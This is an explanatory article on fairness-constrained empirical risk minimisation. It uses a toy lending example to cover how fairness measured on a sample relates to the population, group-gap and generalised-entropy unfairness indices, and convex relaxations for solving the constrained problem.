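# Fairness-constrained empirical risk minimisation, and whether fairness measured on a sample holds in the population

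## What does it mean to minimise error subject to a bound on unfairness?

Fairness-constrained empirical risk minimisation trains a classifier, a rule that sorts people or things into categories, to make as few mistakes as possible on past data while keeping a numerical measure of unfairness below a set limit. Banks, employers and courts use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or parole. A classifier that makes few mistakes overall can still serve one group much worse than another. Research on this problem grew quickly after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled "higher risk", but the company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis.

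Donini, Oneto and colleagues, in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, distinguish methods that adjust a classifier after training, methods that change how the data represent people, and methods that build the fairness requirement into training. Constrained empirical risk minimisation is of the third kind. Its advantage is that the user sets the tolerable amount of unfairness as a number at the outset. But the user can check whether the classifier stays within that limit only on the available data, and the classifier will be used to make decisions about other people.

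### A lending example

Suppose a bank wants to automate its loan decisions. For each past applicant, it has a list of features x (income, debts, years in the current job), a true label y, which is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if they would default, and the person's group, a or b. A classifier h turns the features into a decision h(x), which is 1 for accept and 0 for refuse. Accepting someone who would default is a false positive, and refusing someone who would repay is a false negative. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023) use the same example in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*. They observe that both mistakes can look unfair, because a creditworthy applicant resents a refusal and others resent a loan to someone who did not merit one.

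The n past applicants make up the training sample S. They are drawn from a distribution P, which describes how features, labels and groups occur together among everyone who might apply. The bank observes only the sample, not P itself. It must also choose in advance which classifiers to consider, and this set is called the hypothesis class H. H might contain every rule of the form "accept if the credit score is above t", or every classifier a neural network can produce as its weights vary.

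Risk is the usual name for the rate of mistakes, and it comes in two versions:

- Empirical risk: R_S(h) = the share of the n sample records with h(x) ≠ y.
- True risk: R(h) = the probability, under P, that h(x) ≠ y.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the classifier in H with the lowest empirical risk. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) justify this by arguing that the learner sees only the sample, so it makes sense to look for a classifier that works well on it.

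An unfairness index U measures how far the decisions depart from a chosen fairness standard, and is usually zero when they meet it. One of the simplest of the many possible indices is the group gap in acceptance rates, the absolute difference between the share of group a that the bank accepts and the share of group b. The index also has two versions, the empirical unfairness U_S(h) on the sample and the true unfairness U(h) over P. The unfairness bound γ is the largest value of U that the bank will tolerate.

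A toy case shows the bound at work. The sample has 1,000 applicants, 500 from each group, and H contains just three rules.

| | Sample error | Acceptance, group a | Acceptance, group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 10% | 70% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Rule 2 | 14% | 66% | 56% | 0.10 |
| Rule 3 | 15% | 61% | 59% | 0.02 |

Plain ERM picks Rule 1. With γ = 0.10, Rule 1 no longer qualifies, so the bank uses Rule 2, which makes 40 more mistakes per thousand applicants. A constraint can never lower the minimum error on the sample, because it can only remove rules from the search. With γ = 0.01, no rule in this class would qualify. That rarely happens in practice with this index, because most classes include a rule that accepts everybody, which has a gap of zero.

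In the United States, the familiar numerical limit on disparity is the four-fifths rule for hiring and promotion, part of guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the current guidelines (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024), federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The four-fifths rule bounds a ratio, whereas the gap above is a difference. If it covered loans, Rule 1 would fail (50/70 is 71%) and Rule 2 would pass (56/66 is 85%). Computer scientists often use the ratio to measure whether a tool complies with anti-discrimination law (Raghavan and Kim, 2026).

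The legal standing of the guidelines is now in doubt. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, calls them unconstitutional, and in early July 2026 the EEOC announced plans to rescind them. Existing rules stay in effect until the agency completes that process, according to *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Seyfarth. The guidelines also address a statistical problem that any such bound faces, by allowing that a large difference in selection rates may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

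### The population problem and the sample problem

The bank's real aim and the task it can carry out look almost identical on paper.

| Population problem | Sample problem |
|---|---|
| Over h in H, minimise R(h) | Over h in H, minimise R_S(h) |
| subject to U(h) ≤ γ | subject to U_S(h) ≤ γ |

Every quantity in the left column depends on P, which the bank does not know, so it cannot use them to evaluate any rule. It can compute the quantities in the right column by counting. Donini and colleagues replace the left-column quantities with the right-column ones, and Jin and colleagues do the same with an index from the economics of inequality. With three rules, the bank can try each in turn. Searching a rich class is harder because the counts jump abruptly as the rule changes, so practical algorithms usually work on a smoother substitute.

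The swap can also exclude the best rule. Suppose the best rule in the population has a true unfairness of exactly γ. Its measured unfairness on a sample will be slightly above or below γ by chance, and whenever it is above, the sample problem excludes the rule. Donini and colleagues therefore loosen the bound on the sample by a margin that shrinks as the data grow, which keeps the best rule eligible with high probability. However, the rule they end up with may exceed the intended bound in the population by as much as twice the margin.

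### Constraints and penalties

Instead of setting a hard limit on unfairness, the bank could minimise the sum R_S(h) + λU_S(h), where it chooses λ, the amount of extra error it will accept per unit reduction in unfairness. It then finds out how much unfairness is left. Under a constraint, the bank chooses the limit on unfairness first and then finds out how much that limit increases error.

The constrained and penalised problems can lead to different choices. In the toy case, the three penalised sums are 0.10 + 0.20λ, 0.14 + 0.10λ and 0.15 + 0.02λ. Rule 1 has the lowest sum for λ below about 0.28, and Rule 3 has the lowest above it. No value of λ selects Rule 2, which solves the constrained problem at γ = 0.10. A bank that kept raising λ until the gap fell within the limit would end up with Rule 3. In convex problems, the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the unfairness bound,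 so a suitable λ normally reproduces a given bound, and many algorithms rely on this.

One formula can contain both devices. For a classifier that scores applicants by a weighted sum of features, with weights w, Donini and colleagues minimise

Σ loss(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ‖w‖² subject to |⟨w, u⟩| ≤ ε.

The penalty here discourages large weights to keep the rule simple, and has nothing to do with fairness. The constraint limits unfairness. In it, u is the difference between the average features of the two groups' creditworthy applicants, so |⟨w, u⟩| is the gap between their average scores, and ε corresponds to γ.

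### Three questions about the sample

Say the bank has solved the sample problem and holds a rule with an empirical gap of 0.10. Whether that figure means anything for future applicants depends on three questions, which people often run together:

1. Is the sample index accurate for one classifier that the bank fixed before it saw the data?
2. Is it accurate for the classifier that the bank chose on that same data?
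3. Does the chosen classifier satisfy the bound in the population?

The standard answers all assume that the records are independent and identically distributed. Independent means that one record carries no information about the next. Identically distributed means that every record comes from the same P, as do future applicants. Real lending data may not satisfy either assumption. A bank learns who repays only from people it lent to, so its records over-represent the kind of applicant its staff used to approve, and a recession can change P.

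Even a properly drawn random sample can be unrepresentative. If 70% of applicants would repay, a sample of ten people still consists entirely of defaulters with probability 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. No guarantee can rule out such samples, so theorems in this field hold "with probability at least 1−δ", where δ is the maximum probability of drawing a sample for which the guarantee fails. At δ = 0.05, it fails for at most one sample in twenty. This probability refers to the random draw of the sample. Once the bank has its data and its classifier, the true unfairness is a fixed number that either lies within the stated margin or does not.

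**A classifier fixed in advance.** This case is the easy one, because the sample is then an ordinary opinion poll. For the error rate, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use Hoeffding's inequality: the probability that empirical and true risk differ by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving gives a margin of

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

At δ = 0.05, the margin is 13.6 percentage points for 100 applicants, 6.8 for 400, 3.4 for 1,600 and 1.4 for 10,000. The margin shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it requires four times as many applicants.

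The polling argument does not apply when the bank chooses a classifier on the same data used to measure it, because the bank picked the rule for its good sample figures, and some of that may be luck. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an extreme case: a rule that stores the label of everyone in the sample and outputs 0 for anybody else. It makes no mistakes on the training data, but in their set-up, where half of all cases have the label 1, it is wrong half the time in the population. A modified version of this rule can look fair on the sample and be unfair in the population. It repeats the stored labels for people in the sample, but accepts everyone else in group a and refuses everyone else in group b. It makes no mistakes on the sample, so the two groups' error rates there are equal. Among new applicants, the acceptance gap is 1, the worst possible value.

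The usual remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that sample and population values are close for every rule in H at once. The guarantee therefore covers whichever rule the bank picks, however it picks it. For a finite class, the proof adds up the Hoeffding bounds for the individual rules, so the probability that any rule's sample value is off by more than ε is at most 2|H|exp(−2nε²). The required sample grows slowly with the size of the class. For a margin of 5 points at δ = 0.05, one fixed rule needs 738 applicants, a class of a thousand rules needs 2,120, and a class of a million needs 3,501.

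Most classes in use are infinite, and adding up chances over all their rules gives no useful bound. The bound can instead be based on how many different patterns of decisions the class can produce on a given set of people. A class *shatters* a set of applicants if, for every possible way of accepting some and refusing the rest, it contains a rule that does exactly that. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Cut-offs on a credit score have VC dimension 1, because moving the cut-off can produce either decision for one applicant, but no cut-off accepts the lower-scoring of two applicants and refuses the higher. Rules that accept scores within an interval have VC dimension 2, and rules that accept a rectangle of two features, such as income and debt both within set ranges, have VC dimension 4. The number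 of adjustable parameters is often a fair guide to the VC dimension, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a class built from sine waves that has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

If a class shatters 2n applicants, meaning that it can produce every pattern of labels on them, then the labels of n of them give no information about the other n, since some rule in the class fits whatever the rest turn out to be. By the central theorem of the field, uniform convergence holds for classification error if and only if the VC dimension d is finite, and the sample it requires grows in proportion to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². For a given class the margin therefore still shrinks as 1/√n, though it starts larger. The theorem covers error rates, but an unfairness index is often a difference or a ratio of averages, some of them over a small group, so it needs a separate argument. Jin and colleagues set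 out to supply one for their index.

**Compliance in the population.** A bank can measure its acceptance gap accurately and still exceed its bound on unfairness. Suppose uniform convergence holds for the acceptance gap with a margin of 0.03. A rule with a sample gap of 0.10 then has a true gap between 0.07 and 0.13, so a bank with a bound of γ = 0.10 may well be in breach. A rule can also comply when the measurement is poor, as when the sample gap is 0.02 and the true gap is 0.08.

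A breach of the limit is the more likely problem because of how the bank chose its rule. Where reducing the gap also reduces accuracy, the rule with the fewest mistakes among those that qualify tends to have a sample gap right at the limit. A rule whose true gap is slightly over the limit qualifies only if its sample gap happens to come out low enough. In this example, the bank could protect itself by requiring a sample gap of at most 0.07. It would then give up any more accurate rule with a sample gap between 0.07 and 0.10, including some that would have met the limit in the population.

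## How is a classifier's unfairness turned into one number?

In the lending example, unfairness was the gap in acceptance rates, which depends only on the decisions and the applicants' groups. Most other indices also use the true labels, so suppose that 350 of the 500 applicants in group a would repay, and 300 of the 500 in group b. The following counts fit the error and acceptance rates already given for the three rules.

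| Number accepted | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, would repay (350 people) | 335 | 300 | 290 |
| Group a, would default (150) | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Group b, would repay (300) | 240 | 260 | 260 |
| Group b, would default (200) | 10 | 20 | 35 |

### Group gaps

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates. Since h(x) is always 1 or 0, a group's acceptance rate is the average of h(x) over its members. The group gap is therefore a difference between two conditional averages, meaning averages over only those people who meet some condition:

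|E[h(x) | group a] − E[h(x) | group b]|.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to demographic parity from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. First, a bank can meet the standard by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill intent if the bank has little data on one group. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. In the example, a bank that knew who would repay would accept 70% of group a and 60% of group b, a gap of 0.10.

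Hardt and colleagues propose comparing people who have the same true label. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, the share accepted among those who would repay, so its gap is

|E[h(x) | group a, y = 1] − E[h(x) | group b, y = 1]|.

Equalised odds requires groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. A group's false positive rate is the share accepted among its members who would default. The gap in false positive rates has the same formula as the gap in true positive rates, with y = 0 instead of y = 1. A perfect predictor has neither gap, since it accepts everyone with y = 1 and nobody with y = 0.

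| Gap between groups | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| True positive rate | 0.157 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |

Each rule is best on one row. A bank that cares about demographic parity would prefer Rule 3, and one that cares about equal opportunity would prefer Rule 2.

Equalised odds produces two gaps, so a single index has to combine them. It can use the larger gap or the average, provided that one takes absolute values first. Two recent papers print formulas that skip this step. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) averages the signed differences, which can cancel when one group has the higher true positive rate and the lower false positive rate. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta,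 Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) adds the difference in false positive rates to the difference in false negative rates before taking the absolute value. This second formula gives zero for a rule that favours one group by accepting 90% of its good applicants and 30% of its bad ones, compared with 70% and 10% in the other group.

Papers also differ in what they compare a group with. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) compares each group with everyone outside it, which for two groups is the gap above. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) compares each group with the average over everybody, and *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends this to decisions with more than two outcomes. The choice changes what the unfairness bound γ means. Rule 2 accepts 66% of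 group a, 56% of group b and 61% overall, so the gap between the groups is 0.10, but each group is 0.05 from the overall average. If group b made up a tenth of the applicants, the same gap would put group b 0.09 from the average and group a 0.01.

Agarwal and colleagues allow any constraint that is linear in conditional averages, provided the condition does not depend on the classifier. The condition "belongs to group b and would repay" meets this requirement because it picks out the same 300 people whichever rule the bank tries. The requirement excludes predictive parity, under which the same share of accepted applicants must repay in each group, because who is accepted changes with the rule.

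### Unfairness as unequal benefit

Group gaps measure differences between groups, but not how evenly a classifier treats people within each group. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) adapts economists' measures of income inequality to cover unfairness both between and within groups, and to rank any two unfair classifiers. It replaces income with the benefit each person gets from a decision.

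They set person i's benefit at bᵢ = h(xᵢ) − yᵢ + 1. Someone who gets the decision they deserve has a benefit of 1, someone who gets an undeserved loan has 2, and a creditworthy person whom the bank refuses has 0. Jin and colleagues use a more general version,

bᵢ = c + a(h(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

which gives c for a correct decision, c+a for a false positive and c−a for a false negative. (Here a is a number and has nothing to do with group a.) They require c to exceed a, which keeps every benefit above zero. Otherwise the index would be infinite for α = 0, which involves the logarithm of each benefit.

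The generalised entropy index then measures how unequal the benefits are. With μ for the average benefit, it is:

- for α = 0: I₀ = (1/n) Σ ln(μ/bᵢ)
- for α = 1: I₁ = (1/n) Σ (bᵢ/μ) ln(bᵢ/μ)
- for other values of α: I_α = [1/(nα(α−1))] Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

Economists call the version with α = 1 the Theil index. The version with α = 2 is the variance of the benefits divided by twice the square of their mean. Larger values of α make the index more sensitive to inequality among people with high benefits. (Pérez-Peralta and colleagues print α(1−α) in the denominator, a slip that would make the index negative.)

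The argument for this family rests on a list of properties that a measure of inequality ought to have:

- Anonymity: if two people swap benefits, the index stays the same.
- Population invariance: copying the whole population any number of times changes nothing.
- Zero normalisation: the index is zero when everyone has the same benefit, and Jin and colleagues add that it is positive otherwise.
- The transfer principle: moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one lowers the index, as long as the two do not change places.
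- Scale invariance: multiplying every benefit by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Decomposability: for any division into groups, the index is the sum of a part within groups and a part between them.

Speicher and colleagues cite a 1980 result by the economist Anthony Shorrocks that smooth measures with these properties belong to the generalised entropy family. Other well-known measures lack at least one of the properties. The Gini coefficient, for instance, is not decomposable.

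### Within groups and between them

Let group g have n_g members with average benefit μ_g. The decomposition is

I_α = Σ_g (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)^α × I_α(group g) + V.

The sum is the within-group part, which weights each group's own inequality by its size and average benefit. V is the between-group part, which is the index calculated after replacing each person's benefit with their group's average.

Jin and colleagues illustrate this with ten people in two groups of five, using α = 1, a = 1 and c = 3. The first group's benefits are 3, 2, 3, 2 and 4, which average 2.8. The second group's are 3, 4, 3, 3 and 2, which average 3. The overall average is 2.9.

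| | Index of the group alone | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the first group | 0.0353 | 14/29 | 0.0171 |
| Within the second group | 0.0227 | 15/29 | 0.0117 |
| Between groups | – | – | 0.0006 |
| Total | | | 0.0294 |

These figures differ from the published ones, which are about three times too large because the published calculation omits the division by the average benefit that the formula requires. Jin and colleagues report a total of 0.0848, made up of 0.0478, 0.0352 and 0.0018. The correction doesn't change the proportions, so the between-group part is about 2% of the total either way.

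The two parts can move in opposite directions. Speicher and colleagues open with an example of ten people in three groups and two classifiers, which score 0.2 and 0.3 with α = 2. They conclude that the classifier with the higher score is more unfair to individuals. But its between-group part is zero, because its average benefit is 1 in all three groups, while the other classifier's between-group part is 0.025.

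The benefit function can also be chosen to match a group criterion. If everyone the bank accepts gets 1 and everyone it refuses gets 0, a group's average benefit is its acceptance rate, and V is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. If only the people who would default are counted, and those the bank refuses get 1, V is zero exactly when the groups' false positive rates are equal. Speicher and colleagues use this second version to show how V differs from a plain gap. Suppose group A contains 70% of the people who would default and group B 30%. If the false positive rate is 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, V is 0.06. If the two rates are swapped, V falls to 0.04, although the gap is still 0.2. They attribute the difference to group size, which plain gaps ignore. More exactly, the variance between the groups is the same in both cases, but V divides it by the square of the average benefit, which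 is higher when the larger group has the lower false positive rate.

### From a sample to a population

All these formulas are sums over n people, so they define only the empirical unfairness. To speak of true unfairness, Jin and colleagues replace the sum with an expectation over the distribution P:

I_α(h, P) = E[f_α(b/E[b])],

where f₀(t) = −ln t, f₁(t) = t ln t, and f_α(t) = (t^α − 1)/(α(α−1)) otherwise. They write the expectation as an integral over the features alone. But the benefit depends on the label too, and two applicants with identical features may differ in whether they repay, so the expectation should run over features and labels together.

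The properties carry over to the population version. All the functions f_α are convex, meaning that they curve upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The average of b/E[b] is 1 and f_α(1) = 0, so the index cannot be negative. Convexity also gives the transfer principle, now stated for sets of people with positive probability instead of single individuals. Decomposability follows from splitting the integral by group, with each group's probability replacing n_g/n. The proof needs the benefits to be bounded, and they are because they take only three values.

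### With three benefits, the index depends on two error fractions

Those three values simplify the index a great deal. Let p be the fraction of all people who are false positives and q the fraction who are false negatives. These are shares of everybody, unlike the false positive and false negative rates, which are shares of those with a given label. Scale invariance allows every benefit to be divided by c. With s = a/c, a fraction 1−p−q of people then has a benefit of 1, a fraction p has 1+s, and a fraction q has 1−s. The average benefit is 1+s(p−q). For α other than 0 and 1, substitution gives

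I_α = [1/(α(α−1))] × { [1−p−q + p(1+s)^α + q(1−s)^α] / [1+s(p−q)]^α − 1 },

and the other two cases work the same way. Once the bank has fixed a, c and α, nothing else about the classifier enters the formula. The same formula gives the true unfairness when p and q are probabilities under P, so the fairness generalisation gap for this index comes entirely from errors in estimating two proportions.

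When errors are rare, the formula simplifies further. Keeping only the terms proportional to p or q leaves

I_α ≈ w₊p + w₋q,

where w₊ = [(1+s)^α − 1 − αs]/(α(α−1)) and w₋ = [(1−s)^α − 1 + αs]/(α(α−1)). For α = 0 the weights are s − ln(1+s) and −s − ln(1−s). For α = 1 they are (1+s)ln(1+s) − s and (1−s)ln(1−s) + s. To a first approximation, then, the index is a weighted error rate.

Rule 3 makes 50 false positives and 100 false negatives among 1,000 applicants, so p = 0.05 and q = 0.10. The results below use a = 5 and c = 8, one of the settings in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

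| α | Weight of a false positive | Weight of a false negative | Approximate index | Exact index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | 0.356 | 0.043 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.164 | 0.257 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.031 |

At α = 2, both kinds of mistake count equally. At α = 0, a false negative (refusing a good applicant) counts about two and a half times as much as a false positive (accepting a bad one). Above 2, false positives count more, and at α = 3 a false positive counts about one and a half times as much as a false negative. The choice of α therefore sets the relative weight of the two mistakes, but the axioms don't determine what that weight should be.

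The scale of the index is also a choice. At α = 2, Rule 3's decisions score 0.031 with a = 5 and c = 8, 0.019 if c is raised to 10, and 0.082 with Speicher and colleagues' original benefits, although the decisions are the same in each case. A bound of γ = 0.03 therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing a, c and α, whereas a bound of 0.03 on an acceptance gap means three percentage points. Jin and colleagues warn that if c is too large relative to a, the index becomes so small that unfairness is hard to detect.

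In Speicher and colleagues' opening example, two classifiers make four and six mistakes on ten people, each with as many false positives as false negatives. In that case, with the paper's benefit values and α = 2, the index is exactly half the error rate. The scores of 0.2 and 0.3 therefore give no information beyond the error rates of 40% and 60%.

### Where the approximation breaks down

Constraining the index would be pointless if it were exactly an error rate, because minimising error would then also minimise unfairness. Speicher and colleagues prove that the two goals coincide at zero. If the class contains the opposite of every classifier in it, some classifier has an index of zero if and only if some classifier makes no mistakes. The condition is needed for cases such as a bank that accepts everyone when nobody would repay, where all the benefits are equal and all the decisions are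 wrong. When no classifier reaches zero, the two goals can diverge sharply.

The divergence comes from dividing by the average benefit. False positives raise that average, which lowers the index, and false negatives lower it, which raises the index. If the bank accepts all 1,000 applicants, it makes 350 false positives. At α = 2, the index is then 0.030, slightly below Rule 3's 0.031, although Rule 3 makes fewer than half as many mistakes. At α = 0, the index is 0.028, below even Rule 1, which has an index of 0.030 and an error rate of 10%.

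Speicher and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which a large set of applicants have identical features and one in ten would repay. Refusing them all is wrong 10% of the time and, with the benefits Speicher and colleagues use and α = 2, gives an index of 0.056. Accepting them all is wrong 90% of the time and gives an index of 0.012. Speicher and colleagues prove that accepting everyone minimises the index here, and that doing so can be arbitrarily less accurate than using the most accurate classifier.

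Their experiments show the same tendency. They trained three standard types of classifier on the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and on the COMPAS data on reoffending. They then varied the share of people who received the favourable decision. As the classifiers refused more people, accuracy rose and then fell, but the index rose throughout, so unfairness was lowest when the classifiers refused nobody.

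A bound on this index therefore mostly limits errors, which ERM does anyway, and also pushes the classifier towards generous decisions. Neither effect targets differences between groups.

### What a low total can hide

The index ranks the three lending rules in the opposite order to demographic parity. (The table uses a = 5, c = 8 and α = 2.)

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 10% | 14% | 15% |
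| Acceptance gap | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Total index | 0.0203 | 0.0284 | 0.0307 |
| Between-group part | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0003 |

Rule 1 has both the lowest error and the lowest index, so the bank will choose it under any bound on the index that at least one rule meets. Yet Rule 1 has the widest acceptance gap and the widest gap in true positive rates.

Anonymity makes this unavoidable. Swapping two people's benefits never changes the index, so moving a mistake from one group to the other cannot change it either. A fourth rule could make the same number of mistakes as Rule 3, but with all 50 false positives in group a and all 100 false negatives in group b. It would accept 80% of group a and 40% of group b, and would deny loans to a third of the creditworthy people in group b but to none in group a. Its total index would be 0.031, the same as Rule 3's.

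A bank could respond by bounding V on its own. V does reflect the change from Rule 3 to the fourth rule, rising from 0.0003 to 0.0047. But V can be zero even when error rates differ between groups. A group's average benefit is c + a × (its acceptance rate − its repayment rate), so V is zero whenever that difference is the same in every group, a condition Jin and colleagues call "equal benefit". Rule 2 satisfies it because its acceptance rate is four percentage points below the repayment rate in both groups, yet its false positive rate is 20% in group a and 10% in group b. Conversely, a classifier can satisfy equalised odds and still have a positive V if the groups' repayment rates differ. Jin and colleagues prove that equalised odds guarantees V = 0 when those rates are equal.

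A perfect predictor gives everyone a benefit of c, so the total index and V are both zero, even though its acceptance gap is 0.10. Hardt and colleagues regard this as the right answer, because a predictor that matches the actual outcomes can hardly count as discriminatory. Speicher and colleagues explicitly assume that the labels reflect what people deserve. Zero is the right answer only if that assumption holds. If people in group b default more often because past lenders charged them higher interest, the labels carry the earlier unfairness forward, and neither generalised entropy nor equalised odds can detect it. Demographic parity can, but it also counts every difference in repayment as suspect.

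### Should a single index cover both groups and individuals?

Speicher and colleagues have a serious argument for using the total. Both parts of the index are non-negative, so a bound on the total also bounds each part, whereas a bound on V alone does not limit within-group inequality. Suppose that, among the classifiers that meet some accuracy requirement, one has the lowest total and another has the lowest V. Speicher and colleagues break ties in the total in favour of lower V, so if the second classifier has a strictly lower V than the first, its total must be higher. Its within-group inequality must then exceed the first's by more than the difference in V.

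They also observed this on real data from COMPAS, where they trained classifiers under increasingly tight limits on the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. The between-group part of the inequality fell, which a regulator who looked only at the group gap would have recorded as an improvement. But inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and total inequality also rose over part of the range.

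Their other argument is about size. For a logistic regression on COMPAS, the total reached nearly 0.6, while the between-group part never exceeded 0.01. They conclude that methods aimed at group differences reduce overall unfairness only where those differences make up a large part of it. This comparison is less telling than it looks. For two groups of equal size and α = 2,

V = (μ_a − μ_b)² / 8μ²,

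where μ_a and μ_b are the two groups' average benefits. Because the difference is squared, V can be tiny when the difference is not. For two such groups, a V of 0.01 means that their average benefits differ by 28% of the overall average. The fourth lending rule puts the same 150 mistakes where they separate the groups most, and V is still only 15% of its total. A bound on the total will therefore rarely do much about group differences. Jin and colleagues' own experiments agree: tightening their bound had no consistent effect on equalised odds.

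Researchers also disagree about whether the total measures fairness to individuals. The older definition, from Dwork and colleagues, requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. It compares pairs of applicants by their features, which generalised entropy does not use. Speicher and colleagues object that a court releasing every defendant before trial would count as fair under that definition, whatever the defendants deserved. A milder version of this objection applies to their own index, which can give its lowest unfairness score to a rule that accepts everybody.

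Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue that group and individual fairness are "complementary" and "non-redundant", so that meeting one does not excuse failing the other. They also argue that the two can conflict. Suppose a credit score runs higher in one group, and the bank adjusts its decisions afterwards to equalise acceptance rates. The adjustment must depend on the group, so two applicants with the same score can receive different decisions. But leaving the scores alone preserves whatever inequality produced them. Adding the two demands into one total only sets how much each counts against the other, and the conflict remains. With generalised entropy, that weighting follows from a formula that economists devised for incomes.

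The total is still useful for measuring how unevenly mistakes are spread across people, regardless of group. It is a poor substitute for a group gap, so a bank that has to answer for differences between groups should constrain those differences directly. The bank can also impose several bounds at once. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues compute generalised entropy alongside group gaps and similarity-based measures, and Agarwal and colleagues' method accepts several group criteria together, although its guarantees become empty if the criteria contradict each other. In the lending example, only Rule 2 meets limits of 0.10 on the acceptance gap and 0.03 on the index.

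## How is the constrained problem solved?

Searching a rich class of rules is hard because the error and the group gap are both computed by counting people. Take a rule that accepts an applicant when a weighted sum of features is positive. A small change in the weights usually changes no one's decision, so the gradient is zero and gives an algorithm no direction in which to adjust the weights. When a change in the weights does alter one person's decision, the counts change abruptly. In a sample with 500 people in each group, the error changes by 0.001 and that person's group's acceptance rate by 0.002.

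The constraint can also separate the permitted solutions, so that small steps cannot lead from one group to another without breaking the bound. With a cut-off on a credit score, for example, the acceptance gap is zero if the bank accepts everybody or refuses everybody, but it can be wide in between, so the cut-offs that meet the bound may lie in two separate stretches. Trying every cut-off on a single score is feasible, because 1,000 applicants can be split in only 1,001 ways. A weighted sum of ten features can split them in more than 10²³ ways, and a 2017 result by Blake Woodworth and colleagues makes it unlikely that any fast method works in every case.

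Most researchers either replace the counts with convex functions, whose local minima are all global, or keep the counts and let the bank choose among classifiers at random, which makes the problem linear.

### Convex substitutes

Donini and colleagues take the convex route for equal opportunity. They code the labels as +1 (would repay) and −1 (would default), give each applicant a score f(x), and accept those with a positive score. A decision is then wrong when y·f(x) is not positive. In place of the count of mistakes they use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). It is zero when the score is on the correct side by at least 1, and rises in a straight line as the score moves the wrong way. Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a low average hinge loss guarantees a low error rate. (Their printed definition halves the loss, and the guarantee fails for the halved version.)

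The hinge loss would not work in the constraint, because the difference between two convex functions is generally not convex. There they use a linear loss, (1 − y·f(x))/2. For a creditworthy applicant this is 0 at a score of +1 and 1 at a score of −1, so it would match the count exactly if every score were +1 or −1. The constraint becomes

½ |average score of creditworthy applicants in a − the same average in b| ≤ ε.

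Real scores take other values, so the substitute can be inaccurate. Suppose each group has four creditworthy applicants, who score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5 in group a, and −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5 in group b. Both averages are zero, so the relaxed constraint holds, but the bank accepts 75% of these applicants in group a and 25% in group b.

Donini and colleagues bound the damage. The real gap is at most the relaxed gap plus a quantity Δ̂, which is half the sum, over the two groups, of

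|average of (sign f(x) − f(x)) among the group's creditworthy applicants|.

The proof applies the triangle inequality once. In the example, Δ̂ is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, which equals the real gap. On their five real datasets, Δ̂ ranged from 0.03 to 0.06, which they take as evidence that the substitute is good. These values are small compared with a gap of 0.4, but not compared with a gap of 0.1.

A kernel method scores an applicant by similarity to the training examples, which amounts to a weighted sum ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ of transformed features φ(x). With ε = 0, the constraint requires the weights w to be perpendicular to u, the difference between the average features of the two groups' creditworthy applicants. Standard solvers for support vector machines (SVMs), which minimise hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights, can handle this constraint with little change.

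If the score is a weighted sum of features, the bank can build the constraint into the data. It drops the feature i on which the groups' averages differ most and replaces every other feature xⱼ with xⱼ − xᵢuⱼ/uᵢ, where u lists the differences between the groups' averages. Say creditworthy applicants average an income of 50 and a debt of 10 in group a, and an income of 40 and a debt of 5 in group b (in thousands). Then u = (10, 5), so the bank drops income and replaces debt with debt minus half of income. The new feature averages −15 in both groups, so any weight on it gives them equal average scores.

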